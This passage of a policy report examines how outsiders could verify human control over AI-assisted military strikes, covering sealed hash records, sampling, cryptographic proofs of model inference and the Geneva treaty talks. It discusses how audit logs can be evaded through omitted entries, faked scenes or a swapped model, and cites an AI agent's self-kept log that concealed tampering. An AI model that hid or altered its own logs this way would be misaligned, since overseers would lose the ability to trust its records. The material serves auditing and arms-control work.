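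An auditor can partly check whether the exercise reflects wartime review by comparing how reviewers work in each. If they spent four minutes on each file and opened the photographs during the exercise, but spend 30 seconds and open nothing during the war, the exercise results don't apply to their wartime decisions. The comparison is possible only if the army has kept its wartime review data and outsiders have reason to believe nobody altered it.

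## Recording strikes so that human control can be checked later

An army can give outsiders reason to trust its wartime records without showing them the records during the war. It seals the record of each attack at the time, gives inspectors a code that would expose any later change, and hands over the record months later. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed this for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely operated ones, and Altmann restated the scheme in 2024. Checking attacks afterwards avoids the problem of inspecting software in advance.

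### One attack, step by step

Each control station and each weapon would carry a "black box" recorder, which would hold the full record and stay with the state, and a "glass box" recorder, which would hold only hashes and times. The glass box's hardware and software would be public, so both sides could check that it works and reveals nothing else.

The record at the console contains the video and other data the operator saw, camera footage of her hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify her and the commander responsible. The codes could be stored in physical keys that each person has to guard, and the weapon would not work without the keys. The weapon keeps its own record of events such as a missile launch and the time they happened.

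A drone attack on a rocket launcher would go through the scheme like this (the times and the code are invented):

1. At 14:02:10 the operator selects the launcher on her screen. The black box is already recording, because the record has to start just before the selection.
2. At 14:02:40 she gives the command to fire, and the console's glass box notes the time.
3. At 14:02:41 the missile leaves the drone. The drone's glass box detects the launch and stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data.
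4. The console computes the hash of its record, say 7c1e…b2. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and the 14:02:40 time stamp together a *use of force identifier*. The console's glass box keeps it, and the console sends a copy over the control link to the drone's glass box.
5. Six weeks later, inspectors from the treaty organisation visit the base. They check that the glass boxes work and that nobody has moved them, then copy the identifiers and the drone's hashes. They see no video.
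6. Nine months after the attack, the inspectors ask for the record that belongs to the identifier. The state hands it over, and they run the same hash function on the file.

If the result is 7c1e…b2, the file is the one the console sealed. The inspectors can then watch what the operator watched. They also compare the times, because a launch at 14:02:38 could not have resulted from a command at 14:02:40. The copy of the identifier in the drone's glass box shows that this drone and this console were in contact around the time of the attack.

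Jamming can disrupt both of these extra checks. If it leaves the drone's clock two seconds off, the recorded order of two events one second apart is unreliable. If it cuts the link just after the launch, the identifier never reaches the drone, and a properly controlled attack looks suspicious.

Altmann would let inspectors pick attacks at random or challenge particular ones, after a delay of some months but probably not much more than a year. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, would release records only for inquiries into suspicious events and "possibly also some quota" of random checks. For states that want the codes collected more often, Altmann suggests that inspectors could download them from a national server.

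Altmann expects the added cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote attacks and the hashing software exists. The small amount of storage needed supports his estimate. Two minutes of video at 5 megabits a second take up 75 megabytes, so the records of 13,000 attacks would fit on a one-terabyte disk. Their hashes, at 32 bytes each, would add about 416 kilobytes.

### Showing part of a record

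Gubrud and Altmann write that a stolen copy of the inspectors' database would reveal only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the time stamps would show how many attacks there were and when. An army worried about this could deposit one hash a day covering all of that day's records.

A state could reveal one part of a record while keeping the rest secret by using a Merkle tree, a standard way of combining hashes. Suppose a record has four parts: the video, the commands, the identities and the software's output. The console hashes each part, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results into one top code, which the inspectors keep. To reveal only the commands, the state hands over the commands, the hash of the video and the combined hash of the other two parts. The inspectors can recompute the top code from these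 and compare it with the one they kept, without seeing the video or learning the operator's name. The same method can join a whole day's records under one code.

Short entries can be guessed from their hashes. If an entry can only be "approved" or "refused", for example, anyone who holds its hash can hash both words and see which one matches. The army can prevent this by adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it and keeping the number secret until it reveals the entry.

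### Weapons that destroy themselves

A loitering munition destroys its own black box when it strikes, so Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station before the attack. The station would then compute and store both hashes.

This variant gives weaker evidence than a reusable drone, which lets inspectors compare records from two separate devices, because everything passes through one console that the army controls. Someone who could tamper with that console before it computed the hashes could forge both sets of records.

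Jamming is also a bigger problem, because many of these drones in Ukraine lose their link in the last stretch of flight and continue by machine vision. The record might then end with the operator locking onto a truck. That is good evidence that she chose the truck, but it can't show whether the drone stayed on it or switched to a bus. Wreckage could help if the drone's memory survives, since the last images the console received should also be stored there.

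Inspection also gets harder as the number of consoles grows. Inspectors could realistically visit a few dozen control stations for large drones, but crews fly small attack drones from thousands of portable controllers near the front, which they lose, swap and repair. Altmann says rules for self-destroying weapons still have to be worked out.

### Extending the record to decision support

Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme for weapons and did not propose extending it to AI decision support systems. Such an extension would also record the steps that led to the choice of target, which may have taken place weeks before the attack and in another building.

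| What to record | Invented example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Hash of the trained model's file and of the software around it | Whether the army used the version it had tested and approved |
| Input data and their dates | Satellite image from 12 March; database entry last checked nine years ago | Whether the proposal rested on old information |
| Nomination and rank | Proposed at 03:10 by a trained model, ranked 212th of 1,000 | Contribution |
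| What the reviewer opened | Two images for 40 seconds; one alert dismissed | Reliance |
| Decision | Approved or refused, by whom, when and why | Human approval |

The third row should name the component that made the proposal, a detail missing from the public accounts of the Minab strike. The last row has to include refusals, because an auditor who receives only approved targets can't calculate how often reviewers said no.

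Existing designs contain several of these elements. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an assistant for guarding a military camp that logs all its reports and everything the user does with them. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) sets out a workflow that tags data with its origin on entry, stops for human review at fixed points and logs the whole sequence. For AI agents in general, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information as well as the final output. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent registry that ties each AI system to an identified legal person. Such a registry could also hold the hash of each approved model version.

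The army should hash each entry when staff or software create it, because someone could alter the entries if it waited until the attack. Each entry can also include the hash of the one before it, which makes a *hash chain*. If someone later deletes entry 42, the hash stored in entry 43 will no longer match the entry before it, provided that outsiders already hold a hash from later in the chain.

A weapon's glass box can detect a launch, but nominating a target involves no comparable physical event. An analyst can see a model's suggestion on one screen and type the location into another system as her own find, or mention it to a colleague by phone. The sealed log would then accurately record that a person entered the target, but not that a model suggested it. Armies could reduce this problem by requiring staff to name the source of every new target, but the accuracy of those entries would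 depend on staff honesty.

The treaty would also have to define what it allows. Gubrud and Altmann wanted commanders to have enough information to judge a target "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". A commander who approved a building because software had flagged it would break that rule, and the extended record would prove the violation. If the treaty required only human approval, the same record would show that she had complied.

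### What a matching hash proves

| Question | What a matching hash shows | Other evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the record since the console sealed it? | Nobody has, unless the hash function is broken | None needed |
| Did the army record every attack? | Nothing | Weapons' glass boxes, ammunition counts, outside observers |
| Was the scene on the screen real? | Nothing | The weapon's own video, satellite images, wreckage |
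| Did the person judge the target? | Nothing | Review times, files opened, tests with planted errors |

An army could cheat by letting a drone choose its own targets while the operator approved a recorded or simulated scene. The file's hash would still match, because the file would be an unaltered record of the fake scene. To avoid detection, the army would also have to forge drone data that agreed with the console's data, the crater and any satellite images. This would be hard to do for hundreds of attacks, but easier for a few.

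The camera on the operator's hands can show that a person pressed the button. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove who gave a command, and aim only for an evidence trail that is hard to forge. The camera shows even less about whether the operator thought about the target. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same point about office software, where even a properly authorised approval does not show what the approver understood.

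Missing records are the most serious gap. Zhao proves, for a simple model of auditing, that signing and hashing cannot show that a log is complete if the audited party writes all of it. If nobody records attack 42, the hash chain links the entry for attack 41 directly to the entry for attack 43, with no trace of the omission. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers omitted or invented 28 entries in an AI agent's log. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of these changes, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

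One authentic record of an attack without a human command is enough to show that the army broke its promise, but inspectors cannot show that the army kept it without a second source that would have revealed any attack missing from the log.

The glass boxes on the weapons partly provide such a source, since a launch without a matching identifier would stand out. This check fails if the army uses an unregistered drone or removes the box. Ammunition counts are harder to evade. If an army received 400 missiles, still holds 250 and used 10 in exercises, its records should account for the other 140. However, many armies would consider their missile stocks more secret than their old strike videos.

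### How many records to open

Inspectors can't study every attack in a large war, so they would have to sample. The arithmetic is the same as in the test with planted errors. If 1 percent of the recorded attacks broke the rule, a random sample of 299 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1 percent did, the sample would have to be about 3,000.

A clean sample of 299 therefore supports the claim that fewer than 1 percent of recorded attacks broke the rule. In a campaign of 13,000 attacks, there could still be up to about 130 violations. To be 95 percent sure of catching at least one violation if there were 13, the inspectors would need to check about 2,700 records, a fifth of the total. If a two-person team needs half a day for each record, 20 people would need about 15 working days to check 299 records and 135 to check 2,700.

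These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every violation whose record they open. They can easily see that a command is missing, but they may not notice that a scene is fake. If they recognise only half of the violations in the records they open, they need to open 598 records instead of 299.

A state could also undermine the sample by refusing to hand over some records. If 1 percent of attacks break the rule, a sample of 299 contains three violations on average, and a state allowed to withhold three records as too sensitive might withhold those three. The treaty should therefore count an unexplained refusal as a failure, or let the state show a sensitive record to a smaller group of inspectors at its own site. The inspectors should also draw the sample only after they hold the hashes, using a method that neither side controls, such as public lottery numbers.

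Random sampling can easily miss a rare violation, so when other evidence points to one, inspectors should request the records of that attack directly. Such evidence could be a swarm that reacted faster than its operators could have, or survivors' reports of a drone that circled and attacked people one by one. The random sample is still useful because it covers attacks that left no survivors to report them.

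### Looking for attacks that nobody recorded

A sample of records can't include strikes that the army never recorded. To find them, inspectors can ask the army for its records of strikes that journalists, residents, satellites or other governments observed.

If outsiders observe 30 percent of all strikes and ten strikes go unrecorded, the outsiders have about a 97 percent chance of observing at least one of the ten (1 − 0.7^10).

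| Share of strikes that outsiders observe | 1 unrecorded strike | 10 unrecorded strikes | 30 unrecorded strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10 percent | 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 30 percent | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that outsiders are as likely to observe an unrecorded strike as any other, and that observing one does not depend on observing another. An army that wanted to hide autonomous attacks would carry them out where few people live. If outsiders observe 30 percent of strikes overall but only 5 percent of those in a remote border area, the chance that they observe at least one of ten hidden there is 40 percent. If all ten happen in a single night in a valley with no witnesses, the chance may be close to zero.

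Inspectors need more than a time stamp to match a strike to its record. US forces struck over 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran, about one every 86 seconds. At that pace, if a witness could time an explosion only to within ten minutes either way, the report would match about 14 attacks, so the army could always produce some record. Gubrud suggested that the codes might tie attacks to places as well as times. The army could store the location as a separate part of the Merkle tree and open it when inspectors ask about a particular village. Once it has used a record to explain one strike, it can't use the same record for another.

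A missing strike record does not by itself prove a violation, because a witness may have given the wrong day or another country's aircraft may have carried out the attack. If outsiders report 300 strikes and get the date or the attacker wrong in 2 percent of cases, six reports will have no matching record even though the army has hidden nothing. Inspectors would have to investigate all six.

Under the original scheme, an army could also reply that a piloted jet had carried out the strike, which the rules on remotely operated weapons do not cover. Extending the scheme to decision support removes this excuse. A model can nominate a target for any weapon, so every strike should have a record, including those by piloted aircraft and artillery.

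### Proving which model ran

The extended record names a model version, but the army makes that entry itself and could log the version it had tested while using another. Inspectors could check by running the recorded model on the recorded inputs to see whether it makes the same nomination. They would need access to the model, and the result might differ even if the record was accurate. AI systems usually calculate with rounded decimals, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that the answer can change with how the hardware groups and orders the operations.

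Secure hardware offers a faster check. In *remote attestation*, the chip takes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Current processors and some AI chips have this feature, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI. It adds little delay, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that everyone has to trust the chip's maker.

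That is awkward between enemies, because Iran would have to take a US company's word about a US military computer. The army also owns the machine and could spend years in private trying to extract the key, which would let it sign anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines devices that both sides would vet, such as taps on the cables between chips, and concludes that hardware methods will probably remain possible to circumvent until substantial research has been done. The paper also concerns projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. A targeting model that runs in the back of a truck is far below that scale, and a second, undeclared truck would be easy to hide.

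A cryptographic proof does not depend on the chip's maker. It works roughly as follows:

1. The army commits to its model by publishing a short code computed from the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.
2. When the model runs, the army's computer rewrites the calculation as a very large set of equations in whole numbers and commits to every intermediate value.
3. Random challenges then test whether the equations hold. A prover that changed the model or skipped a step would fail with overwhelming probability.
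4. The inspector checks the resulting proof without having the model. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, it also reveals nothing about the weights.

The time needed to produce such proofs has fallen quickly. An often-quoted figure of about 15 minutes comes from zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. One, Solberg's Sable, proves a run of a 32-billion-parameter model over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the other, FlashProve, which Solberg describes in detail.

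| System | Model | Proving time per token | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 seconds | under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 0.023 seconds | about 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.009 seconds, in batches | about 19 MB | Yes |

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model for Sable, and 70 to 95 times as long for FlashProve. The two systems ran on different graphics processors, so their times are only roughly comparable. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a start-up called Attestable proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, up to about 16,000 tokens at a time.

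At Sable's price, proving one 4,096-token run for each of 13,000 targets would cost about $830 and take one processor two weeks. Price is therefore no longer the main obstacle, at least for language models of this size. For drone video, an army could prove only the runs on frames that led to a nomination.

Secrecy and exactness are harder problems. Sable's proofs would gradually leak a secret model, and an adversary could reconstruct it from about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg intends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve avoids this leak. Both systems' proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, which behaves slightly differently from the original. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the original in 86.3 percent of positions. An army would have to use the whole-number version in its operations, because the proofs do not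 apply to the original.

What a proof covers could matter a great deal in targeting. By default, FlashProve checks only one token of the reply. It can check all the tokens, but it does not detect that someone cut a reply short. If a model answered that a compound is a naval base but that one building appears to be a school, someone could remove the part about the school and the rest would pass as a complete answer. Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should have.

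*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that gives weaker assurance. The prover seals all the intermediate values and reveals only those along one path through the network. Sealing them took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof with a 7-billion-parameter model. The method assumes that a different model would produce recognisably different values. That may be good enough for a customer who suspects a company of substituting a cheaper model, but a state with skilled engineers and a military motive might find a way around it.

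Even a perfect proof covers only the step from input to output. At Minab, an army could have proved that the approved software had processed the database entry correctly, although the entry was years out of date. A proof also cannot show that an officer looked at the output, or that no other model was in use. If an army admits using a model, a proof can help it show which one contributed to a target. An army that denies using any model would not produce a proof, so outsiders would have to look for evidence of the model elsewhere.

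### Which parts exist

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Recording of remote attacks | Routine in armed forces, according to Altmann |
| Hashes and tamper-evident logs | In wide civilian use |
| Glass boxes on consoles and weapons | A design on paper, with no public prototype |
| Sealed records for decision support | Logging designs exist, but no army is publicly known to deposit hashes with outsiders |
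| Remote attestation | On sale, but not secure against a state that owns the machine |
| Cryptographic proofs | Working prototypes for language models, with no public test on a targeting system |

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that tamper-evident logging is older than today's AI. The software built and measured for that paper confirms that it has safely stored the record of an AI system's decision. An army would have to decide whether a weapon should wait for such a confirmation before firing. Waiting could stop a crew from defending itself if a disk is full, but firing without confirmation could allow a disk failure, real or staged, to hide an attack.

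Law has done little to speed up development. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs in many high-risk civilian systems from December 2027, but it exempts military systems.

Gubrud and Altmann called their 2013 proposal a "conceptual sketch". In 2024, Altmann was still asking computer scientists to build the glass boxes, test them in simulations and study systematically how a state might cheat. He suggests that states could later test the hardware together, as Britain and Norway did for inspecting the dismantling of nuclear warheads. An army could start without a treaty by depositing its hashes with an intermediary that other states trust.

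A test that Zhao outlines for office software would suit such a trial. The organisers create a complete set of records containing known violations. They then delete some fields and entries, reseal the shortened log so that its hashes match, and give it to the auditors. The auditors score well if they find the violations still visible and say "undecidable" where the evidence is gone. For strike records, the organisers could also add faked video and a few attacks that only outside observers saw.

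## Agreeing rules and choosing inspectors

Sealed strike records help outsiders only if a rule requires the army to keep them and gives someone the right to open them. No international rule does this for machine learning in targeting. States are discussing rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and the wording they choose will largely determine what an inspector could establish.

### Three ways to word a promise

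An army might have 200 attack drones, each of which an operator can steer to a target or switch to a mode in which it chooses its own. A treaty could ban weapons that have such a mode, require a person to approve each attack, or require the army to record each attack and hand over the records on request.

Under a ban on the capability, all 200 drones are illegal even if nobody uses the second mode. An inspector with one captured drone and readable code could prove a violation without knowing what happened in any attack. Proving that an army complies is much harder, because the inspector would have to read the software on every drone and check it again after each update.

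If the rule requires human control over each attack, the drones themselves are legal and only the way they are used can break the rule. The inspector therefore needs evidence about a particular attack, usually the army's own record of it.

A duty to keep and disclose records shifts the burden of proof to the army. If residents report a strike on a petrol station and the army cannot produce its record of the attack, it has broken the rule, whether or not the drone chose the target. But an army could let its drones choose every target and still comply, as long as it kept and disclosed accurate records.

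| Rule | What an inspector could observe | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon may be able to choose its own targets | Code or a test showing that a particular weapon can | Software loaded after the inspection |
| A person must approve each attack | A command, or the lack of one, in an authentic record | Whether the person thought about the target |
| The army must keep and disclose a record of each attack | Whether a record exists, matches its hash and arrives on time | Strikes that neither the army nor any outsider recorded |

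The second and third rules therefore work best together. A treaty could require the state to record the weapon, the operator's command, the approving officer and any model output in the target folder. The state would deposit a hash of that record with outsiders within, say, 24 hours and produce the record itself within 30 days of a request. An unexplained failure to produce it would count as a violation. An inspector could check each obligation without deciding what counts as "meaningful" or "appropriate" control.

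### The UN expert group's drafts

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. None of the protocols provides for on-site inspection. A group of governmental experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

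GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the group took into its 2026 meetings, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". An inspector could not observe whether control was appropriate to its context, but some of the measures listed under that phrase were more concrete. Under these measures, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out autonomously.

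Suppose an order allows a group of drones to attack up to four military vehicles within 40 minutes, inside a box of two by three kilometres. An inspector with the order and the drones' logs could show that the drones had attacked a fifth vehicle, or one outside the box. However, the draft set no maximum, so an order to attack up to 400 vehicles across a province for a month might also pass if the state judged that it could anticipate the effects.

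The draft contained no duty to keep strike records or show them to anyone. The closest provision required "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may violate the law. An outsider could confirm that an investigating office exists, but not what it found. The unpublished US inquiry into the Minab strike is one such mechanism.

A later draft, from July 2026, came closer to requiring records. It included requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). An army can hardly trace how a weapon reached a decision without keeping data about it, though traceability would not necessarily have given outsiders any access.

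The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted version dropped all four terms after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil, Mexico and Cuba regretted that the language on traceability was weak or missing. Brazil said the term had been in all the previous versions, but it does not appear in the December 2025 draft.

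The final report affirms that "control and human judgment" are needed. Human Rights Watch had wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. Greece was satisfied with the new word order because, its delegate told the United Nations meeting, the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Neither wording would necessarily require a person to approve each attack. Italy described the control as "exercised directly or indirectly", and Türkiye stated for the record that the words do not require constant direct control and create no new legal standard.

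An inspector could more easily check a provision in a late draft for assurances that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. In its comments on that draft, Human Rights Watch asked states to keep the provision. If a log showed a change to the search area with no operator's command before it, that would be evidence of a violation.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

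The group also agreed on a description of the weapons it is discussing. Shortly before adoption, the chair explained to the United Nations meeting that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description. Whether a system fits therefore depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended or what it mostly does. The Kargu-2 would presumably fit even if an operator steered the attack by hand.

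This makes it easier to decide which weapons a future rule covers, since nobody has to establish which mode a weapon was in. It does not make every such weapon illegal. Compliance with a rule on human control would still depend on what happened in the attack.

The group moved away from controls on production. An earlier draft said states should not manufacture, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. The chair deleted that paragraph on 3 September, as recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He said some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. It matters less for inspection because a factory visit would rarely show whether a drone's software can comply with the law.

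### The US directive and the Political Declaration

The United States has its own rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the rule applies to design, a weapon can satisfy it even if the officer in a particular attack exercises no judgement. The word "appropriate" also has no fixed meaning.

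The directive's procedures are easier to check. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. An inspector with access could ask for the signed approvals and compare their dates with the weapon's first use. But the deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking anyone outside the government. The directive also covers only weapons, so it does not govern how Maven Smart System proposes targets.

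The US-led Political Declaration on military AI covers decision support. It calls for accountable use "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Almost any strike by a regular army meets that standard, probably including the one at Minab, where officers reportedly created the coordinates. The declaration also calls for systems that a state's own defence personnel can audit, which is the closest it comes to a record-keeping clause, but it does not require a record of each strike.

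### The outcome in Geneva

The convention's members met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the expert group's work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules. The conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that states will wait until the instrument is drafted to decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

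Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three the draft contained neither. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and part of his account concerns a closed meeting. The Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) confirms the result, but not each step.

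In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, 70 of them members of the convention, a majority of about 55 percent. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a looser test than Human Rights Watch used, so the two counts do not show that 22 more states changed their minds.

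### Why the states disagree

The United States said in September that the group needed more time. It wanted to work out in more detail how the existing law of war applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It proposed specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In November, the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist. Its delegates had also stressed that states are parties to different treaties, so a text restating the law has to be accurate.

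Russia argues that existing law applies in full to weapons that use AI. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepts that humans should control these weapons but wants each state to choose the form and method of control. If every state sets its own standard, an inspector can at most check whether a state follows its own rules, and only if the state has published them.

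States that want a treaty reply that general rules leave too much room for interpretation. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches" and said more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the open questions. New Zealand argued that binding rules would set common standards and strengthen compliance with the law of war. Mexico and others said the technology was moving too fast for another round of deliberation.

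The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons from attacking people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they could do so without a serious risk of unlawful killings, since a soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender. It also wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This would exclude a civilian bus, which can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning but may hold only civilians by the time a weapon finds it in the afternoon.

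The Red Cross proposals would be easier for inspectors to apply than a general duty of control. If recovered code shows that a drone attacks whatever it classifies as "person", the drone violates the first rule, and inspectors don't have to work out what an operator was thinking. A drone trained to attack trucks would be harder to judge, because only some trucks are military by nature.

Some governments fall between these camps. Singapore said that a binding treaty would be premature, and hardly effective, if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Løvold concludes that the supporters should now pursue a treaty elsewhere. They could write stronger inspection rules there, since no opponent could veto them, but the inspectors would have no right to examine strikes by Russia or the United States. Members could still use such a treaty to build and test the recorders.

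### Decision support falls outside these talks

Even if the Geneva talks succeed completely, the resulting rules might not cover most of the strikes in this report. Under the December draft, a weapon counts as a LAWS if it can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". Lavender, the Gospel and Maven propose or describe targets but do not attack them. If a person launches a missile at a target the software proposed, the strike is outside the scope of the talks unless the missile itself selects targets.

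The boundary also gives armies an incentive to add a nominal human step. An army could require an officer to press a button for every target, with two seconds to decide and no information, and then argue that a human operator had intervened. In its draft, the expert group asked states to reduce automation bias, but only in connection with autonomous weapons. Negotiators could close this gap by defining intervention as an informed decision with time to refuse, or by extending the duty to keep records to every target that a model proposed.

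The UN discusses military AI more broadly in separate talks. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. States continued the discussion in Geneva in June 2026. In 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee also had before it a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, according to a United Nations report.

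The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, so neither Russia nor the United States could block one alone. But its resolutions on such matters do not bind states or give inspectors a right of entry. The talks on military AI are also at an earlier stage, with no agreed set of elements comparable to the September report on autonomous weapons. As a modest start, a resolution could ask states to publish whether they record a model's contribution to selecting each target.

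### Who could do the inspecting

The possible inspectors range from a permanent treaty organisation to a committee of a national parliament.

| Inspector | Access | Independence | Enforcement | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation, as for chemical weapons | Declared sites routinely; other sites by challenge | International staff, though member states control budget and policy | Can suspend a member's rights and refer cases to the UN | Many routine inspections, but no challenge inspection |
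| Mutual inspection, as in Europe | Agreed sites, by quota | Each side works for itself | Diplomatic protest, or withdrawal | Worked for years, then broke down |
| Intermediary that holds hashes | Codes and times; records only if the state agrees | Good, if both sides choose it | None of its own | None for strikes |
| National inspector-general or parliamentary committee | Potentially full, including secret files | Varies with law and politics | Can lead to prosecutions, dismissals or budget cuts | Mixed |
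| UN fact-finding mission | Witnesses, wreckage and images; seldom military files | Good, though states choose which conflicts it examines | Publicity, and evidence for courts | Useful on what a weapon hit, weak on how the target was chosen |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has the strongest formal powers. Any member of the 1993 treaty can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Yet no challenge inspection has taken place. A state that demands one risks having to reveal its intelligence, prompting a demand in return, and clearing the accused if the inspectors find nothing. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, for example, Britain asked the organisation to identify the substance but did not demand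 an inspection in Russia.

Governments negotiating a targeting treaty could learn from this by making inspections routine. If inspectors drew a random sample of strike records every year, no government would have to accuse another to start an inspection. The chemical weapons organisation has also shown that it can assign blame without the suspect's help. Its investigators concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, although Syria had refused to let that team in. This would be harder under a targeting treaty, because a model's recommendation doesn't leave physical traces as chlorine does.

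The chemical treaty also lets a state protect secrets during a challenge inspection, an arrangement called *managed access*. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. These measures are sensible when inspectors are looking for nerve gas, but they would hide the evidence from inspectors looking for the software that proposed a target. A targeting treaty would therefore have to list the data that a state cannot withhold.

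In mutual inspection, each side is inspected by the party with the most reason to look hard. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, NATO and former Warsaw Pact states counted one another's tanks, guns and aircraft on site. The rules did not let inspectors enter a building through a personnel door less than two metres wide, presumably because no tank could fit through it. A server that runs targeting software could fit through such a door, so the same rule would keep inspectors out of places where one might be housed.

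The European system also depended on good relations between the parties. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, long before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and withdrew in 2023. Strikes happen mainly in wartime, when an army is least likely to let in the other side's officers. Mutual inspection would better suit allies, or former enemies examining old records after a ceasefire.

An intermediary needs much less access. A neutral government or a humanitarian organisation could store the hashes without seeing any strike data. The army would still decide whether to disclose the records themselves, unless a treaty or national law required it to. The Red Cross has long experience of confidential access to prisoners, but it campaigns for a treaty, so an army that opposes one might object to its involvement.

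A national inspector has the best chance of seeing the target folder and the approving officer's screen. Australia's military inspector-general, for example, had powers to compel testimony, and in 2020, after a four-year inquiry, reported credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. A foreign inspector probably could not have obtained that evidence. But governments can weaken these offices. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and the inspectors general of many other agencies.

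The UN Human Rights Council can create a fact-finding mission by majority vote, even if the state concerned objects. The mission that examined Minab could establish what the missiles were aimed at, but it had no way to obtain Maven's log.

A national inspector could read the secret records, and hashes held by an intermediary would deter the army from changing them before the inspection. If the inspector's report listed the hash of every file it relied on, a court or a later government could check that the files had not changed. A UN mission could supply reports of strikes for which the army had deposited nothing. A country could set up the inspector and the intermediary without waiting for the 2028 deadline.

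### Secrecy and access

Access to records detailed enough to check a strike could also help an enemy avoid the next one. A complete record might show the smallest object the drone's camera can detect, how often a satellite passes, or which features the model uses to identify targets. A few hundred records together could reveal patterns that a single record would not, such as the kinds of hiding place where the army never finds anything.

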